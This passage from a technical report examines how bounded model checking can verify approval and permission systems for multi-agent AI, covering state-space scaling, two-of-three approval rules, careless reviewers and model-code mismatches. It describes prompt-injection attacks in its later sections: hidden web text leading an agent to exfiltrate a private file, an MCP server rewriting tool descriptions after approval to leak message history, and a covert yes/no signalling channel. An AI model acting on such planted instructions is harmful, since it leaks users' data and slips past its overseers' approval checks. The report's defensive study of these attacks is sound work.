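| Zheng and colleagues, Agent2Agent | 4 | At most 12 operations | – | Enough to show the violations found |
| Xia and colleagues | 3 to 7 | No fixed limit | 30 to 7.7 million | Queue limits keep the search manageable |
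| Parakhin | 3 | – | About 2,400 | Judged enough to expose the relevant problems |
| Mallick and Chebolu | 3 to 7 | – | 1 to 10 million | The search remains manageable |
| Sharma | 1 | All states within depth 8 | 324 | Small scope hypothesis |

Only Parakhin and Sharma argue that a small model should reveal faults that affect larger systems, and both rely on a general expectation rather than a proof. The other reasons given concern the faults already found or the resources the search needs.

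### How far a larger search could go

The formula that Mallick and Chebolu fitted to their state counts gives about 52,000 × 1.8^*n* states for *n* agents. That is 0.3 million states for three agents and 3.2 million for seven, but they report that the search covered one to ten million. The figures agree if the reported range refers to all five runs together, because the formula's values for three to seven agents add up to 6.8 million. If the range refers to single runs, the formula is about three times too low at both ends.

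They also fitted a formula to the running time, 0.53 × *n*^2.68 seconds. For seven agents it gives 98 seconds, which means that TLC examined about 33,000 states a second. The two formulas lead to very different predictions for larger models:

| Agents | Predicted states | Time at 33,000 states a second | Time from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.2 million | 1.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
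| 20 | 6.6 billion | 2.3 days | 27 minutes |
| 50 | 3 × 10^17 | 290,000 years | 5.3 hours |

The running-time formula cannot hold at large sizes. It gives 5.3 hours for 50 agents, but TLC would have to examine about 16 trillion states a second to finish in that time. Because the number of states grows exponentially, the running time must eventually grow exponentially too. The formula's close fit for three to seven agents is therefore not evidence that the method will remain practical with more agents.

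A search with 20 agents seems feasible. Storing a 64-bit checksum for each state would take about 53 gigabytes, but with that many states, the chance of at least one checksum clash is roughly 70 percent. A search with 50 agents is infeasible, even if the formula is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The number of states in Mallick and Chebolu's model also grows unusually slowly as agents are added. In one of Xia and colleagues' task families, agents share a codebase and use locks to avoid conflicts. The number of states rises from 525 with three agents and three locks to 2.1 million with seven of each, so adding one agent and one lock multiplies it by about eight. At that rate, 20 agents and 20 locks would produce about 10^18 states, more than Mallick and Chebolu's model would have with 50 agents.

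The number of agents alone is a poor guide to how hard a check is. The largest model in *TraceFix*, with 7.7 million states, has seven agents, six locks and 17 message channels. The tasks that build a complete web application also have up to seven agents, but none of their models exceeds about 12,000 states. An engineer who simplifies the messages may therefore be able to add agents without making the check harder.

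### Teams of up to a thousand agents

Some multi-agent systems are no larger than the models checked so far. In *UFO³*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that divides a person's request among agents on different devices. They tested it on five machines, where fewer than two subtasks ran at once on average. A model with five agents could match that deployment exactly.

Other systems are much larger. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents. 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in one experiment 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum.

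*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two larger efforts to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's direction. In a later experiment, one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Mallick and Chebolu's formula gives about 10^260 states for a model with a thousand agents.

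These experiments don't establish how large an ordinary company's agent system is. Anthropic calls true multiagent systems "still in their infancy". It found that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and result, but have trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

A team of a thousand agents also doesn't necessarily have long delegation chains. The only structure the organizers imposed on the team was one lead who assigned work to helpers, so by that measure its chains were one link long. A check that covers chains of three links could therefore be deep enough for it, while a smaller team whose members delegate to their own sub-agents might need a deeper check.

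### Properties that change with the size of the team

The thousand-agent team is a concrete example of how properties can be sorted by how much they depend on size. Each helper worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment without internet access. Helpers could submit work to a shared collection of files, where an automatic grader checked it. The agents also shared a database for claiming tasks, exchanging notes and recording finished work.

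Suppose the rule is that a proof counts as finished only after the grader has accepted it. If the grader evaluates each proof separately, checking one agent and one proof is enough for a team of any size. The same is usually true of properties that concern one message or one decision at a time. Most of the single-protocol checks that passed in AgentThread are of this type, as is the resource property that Mallick and Chebolu proved.

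Checking that two agents never claim the same task requires at least two agents. If the database lets both read "unclaimed" before either writes its name, two agents are enough to expose the fault. A third agent would matter if the system had a special rule for resolving collisions between two.

Shared notes can carry information through hundreds of agents even though the official hierarchy has one level, because any agent can read a note and write its own version for others to read. Suppose that helpers may act only on instructions that originate with the lead, and that the system tracks where an instruction came from but stores only the last ten authors. A note that passes through eleven agents then loses the record of its origin. A model with three or four agents would not contain this fault unless the engineer also lowered the limit of ten.

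Size affects capacity most directly. When the organizers ran agents on a single shared machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs at that size because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In Mallick and Chebolu's simulations, the system was stable up to about 1,000 agents, but at 2,000 the longest queue reached 8,712 messages. As with the overloaded gateway, finding such limits requires running a load test rather than checking a larger model. In the thousand-agent experiment, a classifier examined every command before it ran, so it would matter what happens to a command when the classifier is too slow to answer.

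The number of people can matter even when there are few agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups in which each user had a separate agent and the agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests. Some products already allow this kind of sharing, including a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add to one cart.

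A rule for such a cart might let an agent remove only what its own user ordered. Testing this rule requires two people, two agents and one cart. None of the checks in the table of published limits lists a limit on the number of people.

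## Approval and oversight workflows: reviewers, thresholds and waiting requests

A rule such as "two people must approve this payment" makes the number of people part of the design, so a bounded check must limit how many people it models as well as how many agents.

Suppose, in the running example, that no email may leave the company without approval. Agent A finishes the report and requests permission to send it to the client. The request waits until a reviewer approves or refuses it, and if the reviewer approves, the system sends the email. Many workflows also escalate a request to someone else, often a manager, if nobody answers by a deadline. Requests and approvals may expire after a set time. Before the system acts, a reviewer may withdraw an approval or the requester may cancel the request.

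Separation of duty requires different people to perform certain steps, such as requesting a payment and approving it. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, explain that fraud then takes two people working together. Under *m*-of-*n* approval, the system acts once any *m* of *n* named reviewers have approved.

### Why *k* steps need at most *k* people

Such rules can require more people than an organization has, and then no request can be approved. Wang and Li gave the name "workflow satisfiability problem" to the question of whether a given group of people can complete a workflow. The problem's input is a set of steps, a list of who may perform each step, and rules that link the people who perform different steps. A solution assigns a permitted person to every step without breaking a rule.

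In the main example, a university submits a grant proposal in five steps. A faculty member prepares it, a clerk draws up the budget, a regulation expert and an account manager each review it, and an account manager submits it. Four different people must perform the first four steps, and the manager who reviewed the proposal must also submit it, so the five steps need exactly four people.

If the rules only specify which steps need the same person or different people, a workflow of *k* steps never needs more than *k* people. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees can complete the workflow. Each step is done by one person, so at most *k* employees take part in a successful run. The rules compare only those people with each other, so the run would still be valid if everyone else left. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability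 Problem*, point out that a software company can use this to test a workflow before it knows who the customer's employees are, by checking whether *k* people could complete it if each of them may perform every step.

The same reasoning limits the number of people needed to expose a violation. If an email goes out improperly after people have taken *k* steps, at most *k* people were involved. A check with *k* people finds the violation if it tries every combination of permissions they could have. But *k* has to count every step people take, including repetitions. Crampton and colleagues exclude loops from their workflows, whereas if reviewers can send a request back for changes, each round adds steps. A fault that involves two requests may also take twice as many people as one that involves a single request.

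*Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints* (Karapetyan, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) describes the wider class of rules for which this works. A rule is user-independent if a plan that satisfies it still does after people swap places throughout the plan. "At least three people must take part" qualifies, but "Dana must perform at least three steps" doesn't. The number in rules like the first is normally below five, according to *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015).

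User-independent rules depend only on which steps share a person. With 1,000 people, there are 10^15 ways to assign five steps, but only 52 ways to divide the steps into groups that share a person. Karapetyan and colleagues search these groupings first and then look for people to fill them, which lets them solve problems with about 50 steps and millions of people.

### Authorization lists and absences

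In a real organization, not everyone may perform every step. Gutin, Kratsch and Wahlström (2014), in *Polynomial Kernels and User Reductions for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, give an example with three tasks and six people:

- Persons 1, 2 and 3 may perform the first task.
- Persons 1, 4 and 5 may perform the second task.
- Persons 1 and 6 may perform the third task.

The same person must perform the first two tasks, and someone else must perform the third. Only person 1 is allowed to do both of the first two tasks, and only person 6 can then do the third. If everyone could perform every task, any two people would be enough. With these restrictions, even five people can't finish if person 1 or person 6 is missing.

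An engineer can still reduce the number of people, but only after looking at the lists. For rules that require the same person or different people to perform two particular steps, Crampton and colleagues give an efficient procedure that reduces the problem to an equivalent one with at most *k* people. They also studied other rules, such as one requiring anyone who takes part in a certain group of steps to perform at least two of them. They proved that no efficient procedure can always reduce the number of people to a polynomial in *k* under such rules, unless a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is false.

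A looser bound holds for all user-independent rules. There are at most 2^*k* different sets of steps that a person may perform, and no run uses more than *k* people with the same set, so *k*·2^*k* people are always enough (160 for five steps).

Rules about relationships also invalidate this bound. In the grant example, the clerk must belong to the same department as the faculty member, and the reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the faculty member. Two clerks with identical permissions are no longer interchangeable, because they may belong to different departments.

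Absences add to the number of people needed. Wang and Li distinguish people who are away before the workflow starts, people who leave while it is running and don't return, and people who come and go. If everyone may perform every step and the rules require *r* different people, the workflow can be completed despite *t* absences at the start if the organization has *r* + *t* people. Fong warns in *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) that *t* may be a fixed share of the staff, such as 5 percent, so it isn't always small. In an organization with 1,000 people, that is 50 absences, which a check with ten people can't represent.

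An absence partway through can block a workflow in an organization of any size. Once an account manager has reviewed the grant proposal, only that manager may submit it. If the manager leaves for good before submitting it, nobody else can submit it. Checking can reveal this problem only if the model includes a step in which somebody leaves, no matter how many people are in the model.

### A two-of-three rule

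Suppose sending the report requires approval from two of three reviewers, Dana, Eli and Fay, and nobody may approve their own request. If Gil, who is not a reviewer, asks agent A to send the report, any two of the three can approve it, so the request can still go through if one reviewer is absent. If Dana makes the request, only Eli and Fay can approve it, so it is blocked if either is absent. A check that includes only requests from non-reviewers would miss this problem.

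A run with one request and two approvals involves at most three people, even when any two of 300 reviewers can approve. The number of approvals required therefore matters more to the scope than the number of reviewers.

The number of steps matters as well. Suppose the system marks the request as approved when the second approval arrives and never looks at the approvals again. Gil makes the request, Dana and Eli approve it, Dana withdraws her approval, and the system sends the email with only one approval still in force. This failure takes three people and five steps, so a check that stops after four steps would miss this failure no matter how many reviewers it included.

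### Faults that need another account, deadline or step

Several common faults in approval systems need very few people. In the table, the second fault occurs under a rule that requires two approvals, and the others need only one:

| Fault | People | What else the model needs | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana has agent A make a request and then approves it, because the system compares only the names "A" and "Dana" | 1 | A record of whom A acts for | Delegate, request, approve, send |
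| Dana approves twice from two accounts | 1 | Two accounts for one person | Request, approve, approve, send |
| The agent changes the recipient after Dana approves | 1 | Two possible recipients | Request, approve, change, send |
| An approval attaches to the newest request instead of the one Dana read | 1 | Two requests | Request, request, approve, send |
| Eli doesn't answer Dana's request, so it escalates to his manager, who is Dana | 2 | A deadline | Request, time out, approve, send |
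| The system treats silence as approval | 1 | A deadline | Request, time out, send |

The self-approval in the first row is a problem of delegated authority, because A makes the request on Dana's behalf. Checking a model that records only A as the requester would miss the self-approval at any scope.

A model that treats each account as a separate person can't represent one person approving the same request from two accounts. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) studies rules that compare groups of users instead of individual users. If each group contains all of one person's accounts, a company can require approval from two people by requiring approvals from two different groups. Agents that can approve requests belong in the group of the person who controls them.

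A check needs only one reviewer to find a request that changes after approval, but it must cover four steps. A normal run has three steps (request, approve and send), and the fault adds a change between approval and sending. A three-step check would therefore miss it, however many reviewers were included. The usual remedy is to tie each approval to the exact action, so that any change cancels the approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten software frameworks for running agents. They found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight frameworks they could test for this. They also found that none of the seven they could test for flooding limited the number of approval requests in a run.

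### What a signing threshold limits

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models behave under different approval rules. In a typical task, an agent receives a claim that an expense has been approved and can request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing. Each task has one version where the claim is true and one where it is false, and the agent can't see which is which. The payment software requires a signed proof of approval. Depending on the rule, the proof must be signed by one signer, two particular signers, or any two of three.

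The researchers also varied how many signers were compromised, meaning willing to sign a false claim. A false claim can get a valid proof with one compromised signer under the single-signer rule, and with two under the other rules. In an experiment with two models, these were the percentages of false claims for which each model requested the action:

| Model | Rule | No compromised signers | One | Two |
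|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One signer | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Two required | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Two of three | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | One signer | 50.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Two required | 50.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Two of three | 40.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Claude requested the action only when a valid proof was possible. Nemotron requested it for 40 to 50 percent of false claims even when no signer was compromised. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude also requested the action for only 0.8 percent of true claims, which makes its low rate for false claims less reassuring.

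In a separate experiment with 48 tasks, four models each received 240 false claims with invalid proofs. Llama 4 Maverick requested the action 130 times, Nemotron 125 times, GPT-5.4 twice and Claude never. The software accepts only valid proofs, so it necessarily rejected all 257 requests. The researchers then showed the models the true state, and the models chose a safe alternative every time.

A third experiment, with 80 tasks and 960 calls to Llama, tested valid proofs of false claims. The system carried out none of the false requests when too few signers were compromised to produce a valid proof, and all of them when enough were. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they provide little evidence about models in general. Zhu and colleagues ran the full experiment only with Llama because Claude and Nemotron had failed the behavioral checks in the pilot.

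With a signing threshold of two out of three and one compromised signer, nobody can assemble a valid proof of a false claim, no matter how many agents try or how often. This holds if each signer controls a separate credential, honest signers never sign false claims, and the software checks every proof before acting. The argument doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a model with only a few agents is enough to check the logic.

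The threshold doesn't limit what agents propose. A formal model in which agents may request anything covers Nemotron's behavior as well as Claude's. But checking that model doesn't show how often agents make bad requests, which take up reviewers' time in a system with human reviewers.

### Queues and deadlines

Suppose 1,000 agents each make one request an hour, every request needs two approvals, and a reviewer takes 30 seconds to read a request properly. Each hour's requests then take nearly 17 hours to review, so the company needs at least 17 reviewers working without a break. Dana, Eli and Fay could approve at most 180 requests an hour, and the other 820 would join the queue. Requiring three approvals would make the process nominally stricter but cut their capacity to 120 requests an hour.

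A state model can represent what the system does with a request that waits too long if it allows the deadline to pass at any step, as with overloaded software checks. A check can then find the last two faults in the table of approval faults with a single request.

The model doesn't predict how often deadlines will pass or how reviewers will react to a growing queue. Reviewers can work longer, let requests expire or read less carefully. If they read less carefully, the property still holds because every request gets its two approvals, but those approvals provide less protection.

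### Reviewers who approve without reading

An engineer can model a reviewer as someone who may approve anything. If the check then passes, the system never acts without the required approvals, but a harmful action still counts as correct if careless reviewers gave those approvals. The engineer can instead model only reviewers who refuse every harmful request, but this assumes that careless approvals never happen. Neither model includes how often real reviewers approve requests they should refuse, which can only be found by measuring what people do.

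Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask people to approve actions while the agent is working, and that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that in commercial agents, the only alternative to human approval is often a language model that reviews the actions, and users have little control over it.

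Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but did not make its effect on the files clear.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The paper advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A system that learns to stop asking after ten approvals could therefore be relying on approvals given without thought.

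Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured approval rates directly. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Share of out-of-task requests approved |
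|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A language model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts didn't lead to stricter decisions. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the out-of-task requests that reached them. That figure isn't fully comparable with the other two, since these participants saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. The requests also varied in how harmful they were. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but most in each group refused to let it post publicly that they were traveling. The session took about 11 minutes and had no real consequences, so it doesn't show what happens after months of prompts.

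Even so, the rates are high enough that requiring approval from two of three reviewers can let through more bad requests than relying on one. Suppose each reviewer independently approves a bad request with probability *p*, and the system waits for all three to decide. The request then gets through with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. At Yan's lowest rate for a single reviewer, 40.3 percent, this is 36 percent, which is barely better. At the highest rate, 66.8 percent, it rises to 74 percent. The two-of-three rule helps only if each reviewer catches more than half of the bad requests. Requiring approval from two particular reviewers would always help, reducing the rates to 16 and 45 percent, but if either reviewer were absent, no request could be approved.

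Reviewers who all read the same prompt are also unlikely to err independently. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an email to an outside address can look harmless to someone who doesn't know that the agent read confidential records an hour earlier. If the prompt leaves that out, Dana, Eli and Fay will probably all approve it, and a fourth reviewer with the same prompt would add little.

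## Differences between the checked model and the running system

A larger check can't close some gaps between the model and the running system, including careless approvals. A larger scope adds more agents and more steps of the kinds the engineer has described, but it doesn't add kinds of steps the engineer left out or change what the property forbids. Premise 3 (the deployed system behaves like the model) and premise 4 (the property captures what must not happen) therefore need separate evidence.

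### A language model that may choose anything

The language model is the hardest part of an agent to describe formally. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agents, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof resembles the one Esparza sketches for systems of every size, but it uses a single agent that simulates an arbitrary program and performs a forbidden deletion only if the program finishes. This agent must be able to simulate the program for as long as it runs. Real agents have limited memory, so the proof does not apply to them, but checking them directly is still impractical.

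As in the running example, engineers avoid the problem by letting the language model choose any permitted action at any step, including one that an attacker's hidden instruction would cause. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a post on a security blog, describes the language model in this setup as a process that can return any possible text. The check then examines the software around the language model, such as the gateway that allows or refuses a tool call.

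*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary and has a solver check each proposed action before it runs. Its proof uses induction on the number of actions, so it covers traces of any length.

An unrestricted chooser can do things that no real agent would do. When a property forbids something, these extra behaviors can cause false alarms but can't hide a violation. The blog post warns that such false alarms can be hard to tell from real flaws. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes an alternative called ProbGuard, which learns from recorded runs how often an agent moves from one state to another and estimates its chance of reaching an unsafe state. But these estimates apply to conditions like those in the recordings, and an attacker can create different ones.

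The modeled agent can also choose freely only among the actions that the engineer included. Suppose the model gives "send" two possible recipients, the client and an outsider. The agent can choose either, but not a mailing list that contains both. TLC can't try every possible text, so the engineer picks a few values to represent all the others. If a fault depends on a distinction between texts that those values don't capture, TLC won't find it at any scope.

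### A hidden instruction, with and without information flow

Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes an attack in which hidden text on a web page leads an agent to read a private file and send its contents to the attacker. Whether a check finds this attack depends on what the model records.

Suppose first that the model records only permissions. The agent may fetch web pages, read files and send data, and the property being checked is that an agent uses a tool only if it has permission. The attack takes three steps: fetch the page, read the file, send the contents. The model includes a trace with these steps in this order, since the agent may choose any action. But the agent has permission for each step, so the trace doesn't violate the property, and the check passes regardless of how many agents the model includes.

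The model can also record where information has gone. Fetching an outside page marks the agent's context, the text its language model works from, as "influenced", and reading a private file marks it as "private". The property to check is that an agent whose context has both marks never sends data outside. A check finds a violation with one agent, one page, one file and three steps. The model doesn't have to include the wording of the text hidden in the page or how a language model reacts to it.

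Zheng and colleagues model content by its effects on later actions and leave out the internals of the language model. Their combined models also list the rights of the software that connects the servers. A trace can include reading a file and sending it out only if that software has both file and network rights, so a counterexample shows which rights made the attack possible.

The engineer still has to recognize every step that moves information. In Snyk's case, the agent sends the file's contents through the same server that fetched the page, because a request for a web page also transmits data, at least in the page's address. A model that represents fetching only as input would miss the leak even with both marks in place. Subtler channels are even easier to overlook. For example, an agent could open one of the attacker's pages to signal "yes" and another to signal "no", without including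 any private text in either request.

Marking the whole context also blocks legitimate work. In the running example, agent A must read private records and email a report based on them, and it might look up the client's website along the way. A more precise model tracks individual values. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for agents, aims to block any action that carries a value from an untrusted source or data not cleared for its destination. It assumes that an agent may follow an attacker's instructions fully but won't deliberately transform values to hide where they came from, for example by spelling an account number backwards. A model that tracks values makes the same assumption unless its agent can also produce disguised copies. Marking the whole context avoids the assumption, because everything the agent writes afterwards carries the mark.

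### Teams that combine strong and weak language models

If every agent in the checked model has the same permissions and can take any action they allow, the agents are identical, as many cutoff theorems require. But real teams often combine a strong language model that plans the work with cheaper ones that search through files. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested whether such a team is as reliable as its strongest member.

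The researchers wrote 180 short fictional facts, each with a question that had two possible answers. The agent had to find the answer in a store of files that contained the genuine record and at least one forgery. Every forgery in the main tests had two clues that a careful reader could notice: it was dated before the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that all genuine records had. In one arrangement, the strong language model searched the files itself. In another, it delegated the search to a second agent and saw only that agent's report. The researchers counted wrong answers that matched the forgery, on questions that the system answered correctly when the forgery was absent.

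They used two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex. The table gives wrong answers out of 180, and a dash marks a combination they didn't run:

| Product and forgery | Strong alone | Weak alone | Strong delegating to weak | Strong delegating to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
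| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

Delegating to a weaker agent did the most damage where the strong language model alone would have noticed the forgery. Wang and Mannby emphasize these cases, but the strong models did not reliably catch every forgery. In Codex, the strong model accepted the forged correction notice 172 times on its own. When the researchers removed both clues from the notice, nearly every answer was wrong with or without delegation.

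Part of the explanation is that warnings get lost in summaries. When Claude Code's strong language model read the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 trials. Only 96 of the weaker agent's 180 reports mentioned it. The final answer was wrong after 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the warning and 21 of the 96 that included it. For the archivist's note, lost warnings did not predict wrong answers, so they can't be the whole explanation.

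No agent in these trials needed to exceed its permissions. The weaker agent read files it was allowed to read and passed on a false statement. A model that doesn't restrict agents' choices already lets any agent report anything, so if the check finds no way for agents to exceed their authority, that result still applies to a team of strong and weak agents. A result about whether content is true may not apply to such a team. Suppose the property is that no forged figure reaches the client, and the engineer models every agent as always spotting forgeries because the strong language model did so in tests. The check passes for a team of any size, but one agent that misses forgeries is enough to make the conclusion false.

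False content can also give an agent authority if the permission system relies on what agents report. Suppose a forged file states that Dana approved an email, and the gateway accepts agent A's report of the approval without checking it. An unrestricted chooser exposes this fault with one agent and two steps, in which A reports an approval that doesn't exist and then sends the email. The gateway can prevent this by looking up the approval itself.

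Agents in mixed teams may also differ in their permissions. In the delegated Claude Code trials, the researchers removed the planning agent's file tools so it could only delegate. A cutoff for identical agents doesn't directly cover such a team. The replay argument behind some cutoffs still works if each helper is the same kind of agent as the one it copies, but the smaller system may then need more helpers.

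### Comparing the model with the software

Trace checking compares a model with recorded runs of the software. Engineers add code that logs each important event, run the system, and use TLC to check whether the model permits the logged sequence. If the log contains an email that B sent after losing its permission, and the model has no such step, the check fails at that event. This tests what premise 3 requires, that the model permits whatever the software does, but only for the logged runs.

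Replay, which Zheng and colleagues used, works in the opposite direction from trace checking. It takes a counterexample from the model and tries it on the software. If the software doesn't behave as it does in the counterexample, the model may permit behavior the software can't produce, an outcome they label "Model-Fail". Replay removes false alarms, but a check that passes gives no counterexample to replay, so engineers have to rely on trace checking.

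Both methods used to require a lot of expert work, starting with writing a model of the existing code. Language models can now write that model. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written models of eleven systems, checking whether each model had valid syntax, ran in TLC, matched recorded runs of the software, and satisfied properties that the real system should have.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model of a spinlock, a simple lock that a waiting thread keeps trying to take, that got full marks on all four measures. The best model of Etcd's Raft code, which keeps several machines' records consistent, satisfied 92 percent of the properties but matched the software on only 15 percent of its actions. An engineer who looked only at the properties would have seen few failures, even though the software mostly doesn't follow the modeled design.

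Newer language models working without special tools have improved less than one might expect. In a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a research society for operating systems, the same team reported that leading language models averaged about 46 percent on matching the software and 41 percent on properties. One model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers, contained both kinds of mismatch. It kept a server's old vote alongside the new one, whereas the real software replaces the old vote. The model could therefore reach states that the software cannot, which can cause false alarms. The model also blocked messages from a later election round, whereas the real software updates its own round number and then processes the message. As a result, the model left out states that occur in every election, and checking it would miss a fault in those states at any scope.

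The logs can also be incomplete. In one of the team's runs, a lock operation got no score because the recorded software had never used it. A permission system's ordinary logs might never record a revocation arriving while an approval is pending, so engineers should trigger such events deliberately.

Models with gaps can still reveal faults. AI-written models in *SysMoBench* reproduced known bugs in five systems, including a bug in which a failed attempt to take a lock unlocked it. But a model that exposes a bug may still be far too incomplete for anyone to rely on a check that finds no faults.

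### What Specula found and missed

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines trace checking, model checking and replay in one automatic system. Coding agents write a TLA+ model and its properties, log runs of the software, and repair the model until it matches the logs. TLC then checks the model for violations of the properties, and the agents try to reproduce each violation in the real code.

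Using trace checking and model checking together prevents an agent from matching a recorded run by adding incorrect behavior to the model. While modeling Kudu, a data storage system, an agent made the model fit a recorded run by letting a machine overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. This change also allowed a delayed message to erase committed data. The model checker TLC found that this violated a basic property.

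Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and 207 of them were new. The researchers reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for about five years. Model checking exposed 200 of the bugs, and the median counterexample was nine steps long. Ninety percent of the counterexamples had at most 18 steps, so a twelve-step limit would have missed at least a tenth of them.

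With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula's models of five systems scored 100 percent on all four *SysMoBench* measures. An ordinary coding agent using the same language model averaged 70 percent on how well its models matched the software. Specula had to repair its models of all 48 systems and revise properties for 36 of them. Of the violations it tried to reproduce, 47.5 percent were real bugs and 48.8 percent came from mistakes in the model or the properties.

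The number of bugs Specula missed is unknown, but runs on the same five systems with different language models show that a clean result can be misleading. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than Opus, Specula's models still scored 90 percent on matching the software, but it found only 10 of the 62 bugs it had found with Opus. It found none in MongoDB or sofa-jraft, where it had found bugs with Opus. In six other cases, Sonnet made a false bug look real by putting the running system directly into a forbidden state. With the still weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, Specula found no bugs.

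Even a perfect matching score covers only the recorded runs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model may differ from the code in ways they missed, and that a bug could depend on such a difference. None of the 48 systems was a permission system for AI agents.

### When a clean result expires

A model that matches the software today describes only that version. Zheng and colleagues tested version 0.3.25 of the Agent2Agent software kit. A few months later, *A2ABreak* (2026) analyzed version 1.0.0 of the protocol's specification. Because one number refers to the software kit and the other to the specification, comparing them doesn't show which results are out of date. Anyone relying on the earlier findings has to compare the relevant clauses. Zheng and colleagues make this easier by linking every step and property in their models to the text it is based on, so a reader can trace a changed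 clause to the checks that need repeating.

Some changes matter more than others. For a clean result about the limits of authority, with agents as unrestricted choosers, the effects are as follows:

| Change | Does the result still apply? |
|---|---|
| An agent gets a new language model | Yes, the check already allowed any choice |
| A person grants an agent a permission | Yes, if granting it is a step in the model |
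| The company adds a tool | Not if the tool adds a kind of action |
| An existing tool starts uploading its input | Not if the property concerns where data goes |
| Managers can now restore revoked grants | No, the rules have changed |
| The number of agents doubles | Only if premise 2 holds |

A change to a tool can also undermine the user's approval of it without adding any action. *WhatsApp MCP exploited* (2025), a blog post, describes a server that offers harmless tools, such as a currency converter, until the user approves them. The server then rewrites the tools' descriptions to include instructions that make the agent send the user's message history to the attacker. If the checked model lets the agent choose any available action, it already includes sending those messages. But to check that users have approved every tool in its current form, the model also needs a step in which a tool's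 description changes after approval.

A clean result should therefore come with the versions of the software, protocol and policy it applies to, the list of tools, and a rule for when to repeat the check. Before repeating it, engineers have to update the model and compare it with new logs, because running TLC again on an old model only reproduces the old result. Specula's complete runs took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57, so repeating one for each major release is realistic.

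### Properties that allow the harm

Suppose a property requires every email that leaves the company to have a current approval, a current version of the attached document and a verified recipient. Agent A prepares two emails, one sending a summary to the client and the other sending the full records to a contractor. Dana approves only the summary email. The document service confirms that the full records are current, and the staff directory confirms the contractor's identity. If a component combines Dana's approval with these two confirmations, the records go to the contractor. All three statements are genuine and current, so the property holds even though Dana never approved that email.

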